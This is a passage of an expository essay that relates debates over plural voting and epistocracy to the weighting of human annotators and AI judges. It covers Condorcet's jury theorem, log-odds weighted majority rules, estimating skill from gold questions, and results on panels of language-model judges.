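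Brennan develops the comparison with existing democracies in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020). Rich and white citizens vote at higher rates than poor and black ones, even where voting is compulsory, so real electorates don't match the population either. He then ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged voters. The best is "enlightened preference voting", in which everyone votes and the government estimates what the same public would have chosen if fully informed, correcting for demographic differences. The second is a lottery in which randomly chosen citizens are paid to undergo training before they vote. Ordinary democracies are in the middle. Plural voting is seventh, and denying some people the vote is last.

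Brennan's reply therefore gives Mill little support, because it defends other kinds of epistocracy and concedes that extra votes for the knowledgeable do worse than ordinary democracy by this measure. The comparison with turnout is also less damaging to democracy than it looks, because a poor citizen who stayed at home can vote next time without anyone's permission, while a citizen with one vote can't get a second without the right credential.

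Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), replies that the objection would rule out every system, including democracy, because it treats reasonable suspicion as enough to reject one. Democracies are usually said to choose well because large groups can be right even when their members are only slightly better than chance. But one can reasonably suspect that the biases of ordinary voters cancel out that advantage. Mulligan cites research suggesting that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

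Estlund anticipated this and argued that unequal votes need a special justification because they place some people formally and permanently under the rule of others. Mulligan finds this unconvincing, partly because everyone still has a vote in Mill's scheme. But Estlund's distinction seems right, if limited, because someone with one vote where others have three is at a disadvantage in every election, whereas a voter who loses under equal voting may be in the majority next time.

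### The objection as selection bias

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), restate the objection in a way that avoids Mulligan's reply. They compare education to statins. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people who were already at high risk. In the same way, knowledge can improve everyone's judgment without making knowledgeable people better judges than other people.

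A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose education raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points. Without education, the 500 members of an advantaged group would be right 45% of the time, and the 500 members of a disadvantaged group 65%. If 400 people in the advantaged group are educated but only 50 in the disadvantaged group are, the educated are right 57% of the time on average and the uneducated 61%. Extra votes for the educated would therefore make the average vote less accurate, even though education helped everyone who got it.

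Ingham and Wiens argue that this bias can come from motives as well as demographic traits. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Those who do may be partisans looking for arguments to support their side, and a test of political knowledge would then select for partisanship. The bias can also arise without any fault in the educated. A minority group may vote against a party because of its racist past, when the party's opponent happens to be the better choice for unrelated reasons.

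These possibilities also threaten Brennan's preferred systems. Enlightened preference voting can correct only for characteristics that the government measures, such as race and income, not for partisanship or ambition. A lottery with training avoids the bias if everyone selected takes part and votes. But Brennan's version also requires them to pass a test, and whatever helps people pass may affect how they vote.

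Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect better decisions from voters who pass a competence test. They don't claim that such voters would do worse, so Mulligan's reply doesn't apply to their argument. But in a country where only the educated voted, the same argument would also undermine the claim that universal suffrage would lead to wiser decisions, and reformers would have to appeal to fairness instead. Ingham and Wiens accept that their objection is not an argument for universal suffrage.

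"No reason" is probably too strong. If knowledge helps, and nobody knows whether the other differences between informed and uninformed people help or hurt, the best guess is still that informed people do a little better. But that guess is a weak basis for making citizens unequal.

### How far the comparison fits annotation

Developers who lack a direct measure of skill also fall back on credentials, such as the graduate degrees of MultiPref's experts. Mulligan, who supports weighted voting, thinks education is the most likely proxy for political competence, since better-educated people know more about politics and show less bias on average. But in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* (2018), he rejects it as too speculative a basis for reform and proposes estimating competence from people's past votes instead. He also rejects voting exams, because nobody knows what should be on them.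 He asks what an examiner should do with someone who knows economics at doctoral level but can't find Iraq on a map. A developer has the same difficulty when an annotator with a chemistry doctorate judges an answer about drug interactions.

A credential also doesn't show how much extra weight its holder should get. Under the log-odds rule, a judge who is right 77% of the time should get about three times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. If the weaker judge is right only 55% of the time, the stronger one needs to be right only 65% of the time to get the same ratio. The Belgian parliament had no such figures when it chose three votes, and a developer who triples the votes of everyone with a degree is also guessing.

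Selection bias can affect annotators as well. Doctors who sign up for annotation work may not be typical of their profession, so the profession's overall accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. Expertise can also come with a blind spot, as when experts misjudged how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts.

The developer has an advantage that Belgium lacked, because many annotation questions have answers that someone can check. Supporters of epistocracy can't show that informed voters choose better, since people disagree about which choices are correct. A developer can give pharmacists and laypeople the same hundred questions about doses and count their mistakes. The count already includes the effect of any bias that matters on those questions, so the developer doesn't need to measure bias separately. Mill thought it impossible to compare the wisdom of two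 individuals, but a developer with enough checked verdicts can compare two annotators and ignore their degrees.

Ingham and Wiens make a similar exception for technical decisions. Engineers may differ from other people in class or sex, but the objection fails if those differences don't affect which of two bridge designs they prefer. A panel can require engineers to declare conflicts of interest or exclude those who have them. A developer can likewise keep annotators from judging a product they have a stake in.

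Mill's limit on the power of the educated is harder to justify for such questions. If both pharmacists in the painkiller example had disagreed with all eight laypeople, the odds would still have been about 72 to 1 that the pharmacists were right. Under Mill's limit, the pharmacists could at best have tied the vote. Mill wanted it to stop one class from ruling in its own interest, but pharmacists gain nothing from a wrong dose. A limit might still make sense as protection against mistakes the pharmacists share, but the developer should then base it on evidence of such mistakes.

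Unlike citizens, annotators also don't usually have to live under the result. An annotator whose vote counts for little has not lost a political right, so the complaint about unequal citizenship mostly doesn't apply, unless the developer has given a panel authority to decide on the public's behalf. The model's users bear the consequences, and most of them had no vote. If highly weighted annotators mark down a dialect they don't speak, its speakers can't strike or vote for a different rule.

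The developer can change the rule and, if the individual votes are on file, recompute every label with equal weights, which is far easier than amending a constitution. But Belgium's problem can come back if the people who benefit from the weights also control the test that sets them. If the most heavily weighted pharmacists write the next set of trusted answers, they will tend to score well on it, even on questions where they are wrong, and so keep their weight. Taking the answer key from an independent source, such as official dosing guidance, reduces this risk.

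Mill wanted people to understand why others had more votes. Mulligan would keep each voter's estimated competence secret so that nobody could act superior. Secrecy may spare people's feelings, but it prevents them from noticing errors in their own scores. Mill's condition seems better for annotators, because their work and pay may depend on such scores. The developer can tell them how it measures skill without revealing which questions are tests.

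The demographic objection still applies to questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. Pharmacists may be more cautious than the public because of their training and legal duties, and there is no answer key for checking whether that caution is a mistake.

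## Calculating the best weights when skill is known

A developer who knows that pharmacists make fewer mistakes than laypeople still has to decide how much more weight to give their votes. Probability theory can be used to calculate the exact weights if the developer knows every judge's skill and the judges' mistakes are independent. In practice, developers have to estimate skill, and judges often share mistakes, but the ideal case still shows what weights to aim for and how much they can improve on a simple majority.

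### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on the accuracy of group votes in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions. There are two answers, one of them correct, and both are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The judges are independent, all have the same skill p, and decide by simple majority.

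With an odd number N of judges, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of judges who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h judges out of N. As the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half, falls towards 0 if p is below one half, and stays at one half if p is exactly one half.

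How fast P rises depends heavily on p. When each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of thirteen is right 99.3% of the time. When each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of thirteen is right only 77.1% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 130 judges.

Grofman and colleagues report that the accuracy of a very large group also approaches 100% when skills differ, if the average skill is above one half. In a small group that meets this condition, the majority can still be wrong more often than right. In one of their examples, one judge is always right and two are each right 28% of the time. The average skill is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two poor judges outvote the perfect one whenever they are both wrong.

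### Deriving the weights from Bayes' theorem

To find the best rule when judges differ in skill, we keep Condorcet's assumptions about the answers and independence, but no longer assume equal skill or require a simple majority. The two answers are A and B, and judge i is right with probability p_i, whichever answer is correct.

By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds that A is correct by the probability of that evidence if A is correct, divided by its probability if B is correct. Judge i votes for A with probability p_i if A is correct and 1 − p_i if B is correct. So a vote for A multiplies the odds of A by p_i/(1 − p_i), and a vote for B divides them by the same number.

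The odds start at 1, because both answers are equally likely. Since the judges are independent, the developer can multiply the effects of all the votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of A = (sum of w_i over votes for A) − (sum of w_i over votes for B), where w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

If the result is positive, A is more likely to be correct than B, so the developer should choose A. This rule is a weighted majority vote with log-odds weights. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes.

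| Skill | Odds of being right | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Several people found this rule independently. The economists Nitzan and Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) as a rule for groups such as the managers of a firm. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proved it in 1979 and published it with Grofman in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). They later learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same derivation for panels of language models.

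The developer can relax some of the assumptions without changing the judges' weights. If A was already more likely than B before the vote, the developer adds A's prior log-odds to the sum, as *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) shows. For example, if 90% of similar answers have turned out to be correct, that record counts as much as one more judge with 90% skill voting "correct". If one mistake is worse than the other, the developer can require a larger lead before choosing the riskier answer.

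Kontorovich and Avital also cover judges whose accuracy depends on which answer is correct. Suppose a lenient annotator approves 95% of correct medical answers but also 60% of wrong ones. An approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A rejection divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. On the logarithmic scale, this annotator's rejection should therefore weigh about four and a half times as much as an approval.

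For questions with more than two options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula in *Beyond Majority Voting: LLM Aggregation by Leveraging Higher-Order Information*. If there are K options and the developer shuffles their order, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). A judge who is right 40% of the time does worse than random guessing on a two-way choice but better on a four-way choice, where the judge gets a weight of 0.69.

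### Two strong judges and three weaker ones

Shapley and Grofman's main example has five judges, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the better judges alone. Log-odds weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%.

Each strong judge has a weight of 2.20 and each weaker judge has 0.41. If the two strong judges agree, they decide the result, because their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the other three judges' 1.22. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the majority of the three weaker judges decides. That majority is right 64.8% of the time.

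| The two strong judges | How often this happens | Best judge alone is right | Simple majority is right | Weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 100% | 93.6% | 100% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 50% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

The weighted vote beats the best judge only when the two strong judges disagree. Following either one then gives the right answer only half the time, and even weak judges can do better than that. The weighted vote beats a simple majority because the weaker judges can no longer outvote the two strong judges when both are right. The weaker judges also can't correct the strong ones when both are wrong, but that happens on only 1% of questions.

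The weights in this example differ from those in the original. Shapley and Grofman give weights of .9542 for a skill of .9 and .1761 for a skill of .6, and say they used natural logarithms, but these are base-10 logarithms. The error doesn't affect the relative weights, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant. A judge with a skill of .9 still counts 5.4 times as much as one with a skill of .6.

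Weighting judges by log-odds rather than plain accuracy can change the result. If the weights were the accuracies, .9 and .6, the two strong judges would have a total weight of 1.8, and so would the three weaker ones. The strong judges could then only tie a vote they should win. Accuracy weights differ too little between strong and weak judges, partly because someone who guesses at random still gets half a vote.

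*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared these rules on real AI judges, using half the questions to estimate skill and the other half to test the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, a simple majority of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Accuracy weights raised this only to 70.7%, while log-odds weights raised it to 73.9%. On RewardBench, a larger benchmark with 104 judges, the figures were 90.2%, 91.0% and 93.6%.

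These results also show that real panels can be far from the ideal. When Li kept only the three judges who had done best on the first half of JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 80.3%. In theory, if the judges' skills are known, removing some of them cannot make the best rule more accurate, because that rule could already give them zero weight. Errors in the estimated skills may explain part of this discrepancy, and shared mistakes probably explain much of the rest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a majority of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a model that assumed independent judges predicted about 94%.

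### Weight and power

A judge's weight depends only on that judge's skill, but a judge's power, meaning how often the judge's vote can change the outcome, also depends on who else is on the panel. Shapley and Grofman illustrate this with two three-judge panels.

In the first panel, the judges have skills of .55, .60 and .70 and weights of 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third judge outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to let that judge decide alone. This gives 70% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for simple majority. The second judge's vote never changes the result, even though it has almost half the weight of the third judge's.

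If the first judge's skill rises from .55 to .65, that judge's weight rises to 0.62. Any two judges together now outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. All three judges now have equal power, although the second and third judges' weights haven't changed.

Accuracy changes smoothly despite this jump in power. The best rule switches when the first judge's skill passes about .609, where both rules are right 70% of the time. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) notes that these are the only two rules worth considering for three judges. The best judge should decide alone when their odds of being right exceed the product of the other two judges' odds.

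The same thing happens in larger panels. Suppose a third judge with a skill of .9 joins the panel of five. At least two of the three strong judges will always agree, which gives their side a lead of at least 2.20 over the third. The three weaker judges still have weights of 0.41 each, but these add up to only 1.22, so they can no longer affect any verdict.

Because a judge's weight doesn't depend on the rest of the panel, a developer can calculate it once for each kind of question and use it on any panel of independent judges. But the weights alone don't show how much influence each judge has. A developer concerned about influence or fairness has to check how often each vote can change the result on a particular panel.

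### Different weights, same decisions

Other weights work as well as log-odds weights in the five-judge example. Shapley and Grofman list several. One set gives each strong judge .26 and each weaker judge .16, a ratio of less than two to one. Another gives them .47 and .02, a ratio of more than twenty to one. Both sets lead to the same verdict for every possible pattern of votes.

If judges of equal skill get equal weight, the weights only need to ensure that two strong judges outweigh three weaker ones. Any ratio above 1.5 between a strong judge's weight and a weaker judge's is enough. If the developer knows that the weaker judges are right 60% of the time, any estimate above about 65% for the strong judges gives the best rule. Small panels are therefore fairly robust to errors in estimated skill, except near a point where the best rule changes.

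Only a few rules can be best for a small panel. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1983) finds that three rules can be best for four judges and seven for five, if the judges are ranked from most to least skilled. Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, lists the seven rules for five judges and reports how often each is best when the judges' skills are drawn uniformly at random from 50% to 100%. The third column below applies each rule to Shapley and Grofman's example.

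| Votes, best judge first | How the panel decides | Accuracy in the example | How often the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The best judge decides alone | 90.0% | 19.9% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The best judge decides unless all four others disagree | 91.4% | 10.7% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | The best four vote, and the best judge breaks ties | 91.8% | 22.9% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | The best judge needs the support of either of the next two, or of both the last two | 92.2% | 19.4% |
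| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | The best three decide by majority | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The best two decide if they agree, and the others break ties | 92.7% | 7.4% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | All five decide by majority | 87.7% | 2.2% |

Equal votes are the best rule for only about one panel in 45. In the example, equal votes are also the worst of the seven rules, while five of the other six are within 1.3 percentage points of one another. So a developer can get most of the benefit by giving somewhat more weight to the better judges, even without knowing the exact best rule.

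Screening judges and then taking a simple majority vote among those selected can also backfire. Karotkin (1993), in *Inferiority of restricted majority decision rules*, proved that for any group, the worst weighted majority rule is one that lets a committee decide by simple majority. Changing the committee's size slightly can therefore replace the best rule with the worst.

### Judges who are wrong more often than right

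A judge with a skill below one half has a negative weight, because the odds of being right are below 1 and the logarithm of such a number is negative. A vote for A from this judge is evidence for B. On two-way questions, a judge who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, while one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The developer can learn as much from the first judge as from the second by reversing the first judge's votes. Only a judge with a skill of exactly one half provides no information.

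An annotator's accuracy might fall below one half if they misread the instructions and mark the worse answer each time. The same might happen to an AI judge that tends to pick longer answers, on questions where the correct answer is usually the shorter one.

Even so, reversing a judge's votes is riskier than ignoring them. If the developer's estimate is wrong and the judge's true skill is above one half, a negative weight makes mostly correct votes count against the right answer. The gain is also small when skill is close to one half. Li found two AI judges with skills of 41% and 45% on one benchmark, which would give them weights of only −0.36 and −0.20. Li's theory recommends reversing such votes, but in practice he advises filtering out judges who are reliably below chance. That seems sensible unless the developer knows why the judge is wrong and expects the cause to persist.

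### How small the error can get

Listing every pattern of votes becomes impractical for large panels, since thirty judges can vote in more than a billion ways. Berend and Kontorovich (2014), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a limit on the error that the developer can calculate directly from the skills:

probability of error ≤ exp(−F/2), where F = Σ (p_i − ½) · log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

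The logarithms here must be natural. F is the expected total weight on the correct side minus half of the panel's total weight. The vote can go wrong only if the weight on the correct side is at least F below its expected value, and Berend and Kontorovich show that the probability of this is at most exp(−F/2). They also prove a lower bound on the probability of error, so it can't be very small unless F is large.

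The amount a judge adds to F depends only on that judge's skill. A judge with a skill of .9 adds 0.88, one with a skill of .6 adds 0.04, and one with a skill of .5 adds nothing. A judge with a skill below .5 adds as much as one equally far above .5, because both factors are then negative and their product is positive.

By this measure, one judge at .9 is worth about 22 judges at .6, even though the ratio of their weights is only 5.4. Six weaker judges can outvote a strong one if they all agree, but they usually split, and most of their votes cancel out. A majority vote among independent judges at .6 would need about 40 of them to match the accuracy of one judge at .9.

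The bound is useful for showing what makes a panel accurate, but too loose for predicting its error. In the five-judge example, F is 1.88, so the bound allows an error of up to 39%, while the true error is 7.3%. Kontorovich and Avital's formulas narrow the range to between 3.4% and 16.9%. A developer who relied on exp(−F/2) to keep the error below 1% would use 23 judges with a skill of .8, when 13 are enough.

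### When equal weights lose little

When all judges are equally skilled, their log-odds weights are equal, so simple majority is the best rule. This roughly applies when a developer asks one AI model the same question several times, if its answers are independent.

Simple majority can remain best when skills differ a little. For an odd number of judges, it remains best if the least skilled judges who could form a majority have more combined weight than everyone else. On a panel of five, the three weakest must outweigh the two strongest. If the three weakest are right 80% of the time, the other two can be right up to 89% of the time before weighting changes any verdict. If the three weakest are right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 65%.

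Past that limit, the loss grows gradually. In a panel of five with three judges at 60%, ignoring the difference in skill lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points if the other two are at 70%, 3.2 points if they are at 80%, and 5.0 points if they are at 90%. Ai, Pan and colleagues simulated a panel of four judges with skills of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on questions with two possible answers. Simple majority was right 85.1% of the time, the best judge 90.3%, and the best weighted vote 91.4%. Under the weighted vote, the best judge's answer wins unless the other three all disagree with it.

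Equal weights are also nearly as accurate as the best weights when a panel is large and none of its members is close to guessing. Grofman and colleagues suggest that the best weights rarely improve much on simple majority in large groups, though they cite unfinished work for this. Their claim holds for a panel of 21 independent judges, ten with a skill of .8 and eleven with .7, where simple majority is wrong on 0.66% of questions and the best weighted vote on 0.55%. Few developers would think this difference justifies measuring everyone's skill.

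But a large panel alone doesn't make equal weights safe. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes panels in which a few experts are outnumbered by people who answer at random. Suppose three experts are each right 95% of the time and 98 other annotators answer at random. A simple majority is right about 61% of the time. Log-odds weights give the 98 a weight of zero, and the experts' majority vote is then right 99.3% of the time.

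## Measuring skill with an answer key

The log-odds rule requires each judge's skill to be known, but a developer usually has to estimate it. The most direct way is to mix gold questions (questions with trusted answers) into a judge's ordinary work and count how many verdicts match those answers.

If no test suite or official guidance supplies the answer key, specialists can agree on the answers in advance. If the real questions are about the future, the developer can use similar questions about the past, whose answers are known. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a study in which experts estimated how prices would change after Brexit. An independent facilitator tested them on past changes in food prices.

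Whoever writes the answer key decides what counts as skill. Many grammar benchmarks consist of sentence pairs in which the designer intends only one sentence to be acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which AI models matched the intended labels better than people did. The study's researchers argued that the human "errors" often reflect real variation in what speakers accept. A developer who scores people against such a key is partly measuring how well they guess the designer's intention. Having an AI model check the key won't help much, because a model that matches the designer's labels better than people do will miss the cases where people disagree.

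Gold questions should also resemble the questions that the judge will face. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that AI models could stand in for people when judging the colours in pictures of skin lesions but struggled with the lesions' asymmetry and borders, a difference that a single score for skin lesions would hide.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, measured how much accuracy improves when each model gets a separate weight for each subject. They had seven language models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights. On the remaining questions, accuracy was 93.3% with one weight per model and 94.3% with separate weights for each subject.

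Difficulty matters as much as subject. Suppose an annotator spots 95% of obvious bugs but only 60% of subtle ones. If the gold questions covered only obvious bugs, this annotator would get a weight of 2.94, which is about seven times too high for subtle ones.

### What twenty gold questions can show

If an annotator gets 18 of 20 gold questions right, the estimated skill is 90% and the log-odds weight is 2.20. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, runs from .70 to .97, which corresponds to weights from 0.84 to 3.55. So the developer can't tell whether this annotator should count about twice as much as someone who is right 60% of the time, or nearly nine times as much. If the annotator got 180 of 200 right instead, the weights would range from 1.74 to 2.65.

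The best judges are the hardest to weight accurately, because their weight depends on how rare their mistakes are, and they make few or none on a short test. A judge with 99% skill will get a perfect score on 20 questions 82% of the time, compared with 36% for a judge with 95% skill and 12% for one with 90% skill. Their correct weights are 4.60, 2.94 and 2.20, but a perfect score doesn't show which of these weights a judge should get.

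Gold questions that resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests. If 20 questions all come from the same drug leaflet, an annotator who misreads the leaflet may get many of them wrong. If the correlation between the results on any two questions is only 0.1, the 20 questions provide about as much information as 7 independent ones.

### Two weights for short records

The plain log-odds formula gives infinite weight to any judge with a perfect record, even one who got just 2 out of 2 right, because that judge's estimated skill is 100%. Berend and Kontorovich analyse two remedies.

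The cautious rule sets each judge's weight to their estimated skill minus one half. Someone who seems to guess gets 0, and nobody gets more than 0.5. Near one half, this weight is almost exactly a quarter of the log-odds weight, so the two rules give weak judges nearly the same relative weights. But a judge at 99% gets about eleven times the log-odds weight of a judge at 60%, and only about five times the cautious weight, so the cautious rule can't make full use of one outstanding expert. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, if the skills are known, cautious weights never raise the error rate by more than 1/16, or about 6 percentage points. In Shapley and Grofman's panel of two judges at 90% and three at 60%, cautious weights do no worse, because the two strong judges (0.4 each) still outweigh the other three (0.1 each).

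The other remedy comes from Bayesian statistics. Before the test, the developer treats every skill from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the judge then gets c out of n gold questions right, the best weight is

log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

This amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record.

| Record | Plain log-odds weight | Bayesian weight | Cautious weight |
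|---|---|---|---|
| No questions yet | undefined | 0 | undefined |
| 2 of 2 | infinite | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 3.04 | 0.50 |
| 180 of 200 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 0.40 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. The cautious weight doesn't account for how many questions a judge has answered, so a judge with 2 out of 2 correct outranks one with 180 out of 200. The Bayesian weight ranks the second judge higher, which is more sensible.

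Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules in simulations with five judges. In one simulation, they picked the judges' skills to put the cautious rule at the greatest disadvantage. The plain log-odds rule still did worse than the cautious rule on very short records, and it needed about 13 gold questions per judge to become the best of the three. In another simulation, they drew the skills at random from 0 to 100%. The Bayesian rule was then best at every record length, and the plain rule needed about 60 questions per judge to overtake the cautious one. The plain rule did poorly partly because two judges with perfect records sometimes disagreed, which set one infinite weight against another, and the researchers counted those cases as errors.

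The second simulation favours the Bayesian rule because the rule's starting assumption was exactly true there. Few annotation projects recruit as many people below chance as above it. But the developer can use a different assumption by changing the number of imaginary answers. Suppose an annotator is right about 80% of the time on code in general and has just got 9 out of 10 right on database queries. The developer might treat the general record as worth ten imaginary answers, 8 right and 2 wrong. The weight for database queries is then log((9 + 8)/(1 + 2)), or 1.73. This is a reasonable way to get separate weights for many kinds of question without hundreds of gold questions for each. The developer has to judge how many imaginary answers to add, and can check the choice on gold questions held back from the weighting.

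### When equal weights beat estimated ones

Economists have long combined forecasts of quantities such as growth or inflation, and weights estimated from past performance have often disappointed them. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights that should be optimal often do worse than a simple average. James Stock and Mark Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after finding that the best schemes often made little or no use of the forecasters' records.

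The usual explanation is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) summarises work by Smith and Wallis, who showed that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. It also reports Elliott's finding that the largest possible gain over a simple average is often too small to make up for these errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a trade-off between the bias of equal weights, which ignore real differences in skill, and the variance of estimated weights, which change from sample to sample.

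The same thing happens with votes. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time. A simple majority is then right 89.6% of the time. If the developer doesn't know their skill, gives each judge ten gold questions and applies the Bayesian weights, scores of 10, 7 and 7 produce weights of 2.40, 0.69 and 0.69, and the luckiest judge decides every question alone. Over all possible scores, one judge decides every question alone about two times in five, and the panel's average accuracy falls to about 86%. The Bayesian correction shrinks each weight but doesn't account for the judges being equally good. Weighting has more to offer in a panel with real differences in skill, such as Shapley and Grofman's.

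Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the puzzle of why simple averages are so hard to beat results from the way researchers usually produce combined forecasts. The tests that compare those forecasts have little chance of detecting a real difference, so they rarely show that a weighted combination is better even when it is. They show that more efficient estimation avoids the problem where it is feasible. If they are right, a developer whose weights fail to beat a simple majority on 100 held-out questions has learned little, because the weights may be useless or the test may be too small to show their benefit.

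Changes over time may also explain part of the puzzle, since a forecaster's old record can stop being a good guide to their current skill. This is a particular problem with AI judges, because when a provider updates the model, its gold-question record comes from the previous version.

### Cooke's performance weights

Risk analysts have had more success with unequal weights. In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, experts estimate unknown quantities and answer seed questions, his name for gold questions. For each quantity, they give a best estimate and a range of values.

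*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the two scores used to set the weights. Calibration measures whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. The weight is the product of the two scores. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), experts who score below a cutoff get a weight of zero.

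*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared these weights with two alternatives in 45 studies. Cooke's weights had the highest score in 27 studies and beat equal weights in 44. But the comparison was flawed because it scored the combined forecasts with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) addressed the second flaw by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scoring the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, and their calibration on the held-out questions was worse than with equal weights. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the user values precision against the risk of being confidently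 wrong.

Critics also doubt that the tests are long enough. Bolger and Rowe, whose objection appears in the comparison with SHELF, argue that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. This is a strong objection to treating the exact weights as meaningful. It matters less if the main benefit comes from giving very little weight to experts who are badly wrong, because ten questions may be enough to identify them. The seed questions may also depend on one another, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

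Zheng and Zhang borrowed Cooke's approach for an experiment with language models but used a simpler score. Each model stated a probability for every option, and its weight depended on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. This score penalizes confident errors far more than hesitant ones.

| Panel and test | Simple majority | Performance weights | Best single model |
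|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, MMLU | 94.2% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three similar models, MMLU-Pro (harder) | 87.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

As the work on forecasting would predict, weights make little difference among similar models and more in a mixed panel. The weighted panel of seven still did slightly worse than its best member alone on the harder test, but it made fewer confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, Zheng and Zhang found that the weighted panel gave a wrong answer with a stated probability above 70% on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best single model.

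### Dropping weak judges or keeping them

A developer can also use gold questions to keep only the few best judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* argues against this when the developer wants a trustworthy probability rather than just a winner. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 AI judges on four benchmarks of answer pairs with known winners.

His measure is log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to the correct answer). A perfect forecast scores 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.69. Log-odds weights at first had a log loss of 1.23 on JudgeBench, far worse than always forecasting 50%, even though they picked the correct answer more often than a simple majority vote. The rule treats the judges as independent, so when many of the 38 judges make the same mistake, it gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

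Li's remedy is to calibrate the panel. He fitted a three-parameter curve that turns the panel's raw probability into a more realistic one, using the same half of each benchmark that set the weights. He repeated the procedure for 100 random splits.

| Benchmark | Judges | Log loss, full panel | Log loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | .016 | .019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | .006 | .007 |
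| RewardBench 2 | 174 | .006 | .013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | .012 | .014 |

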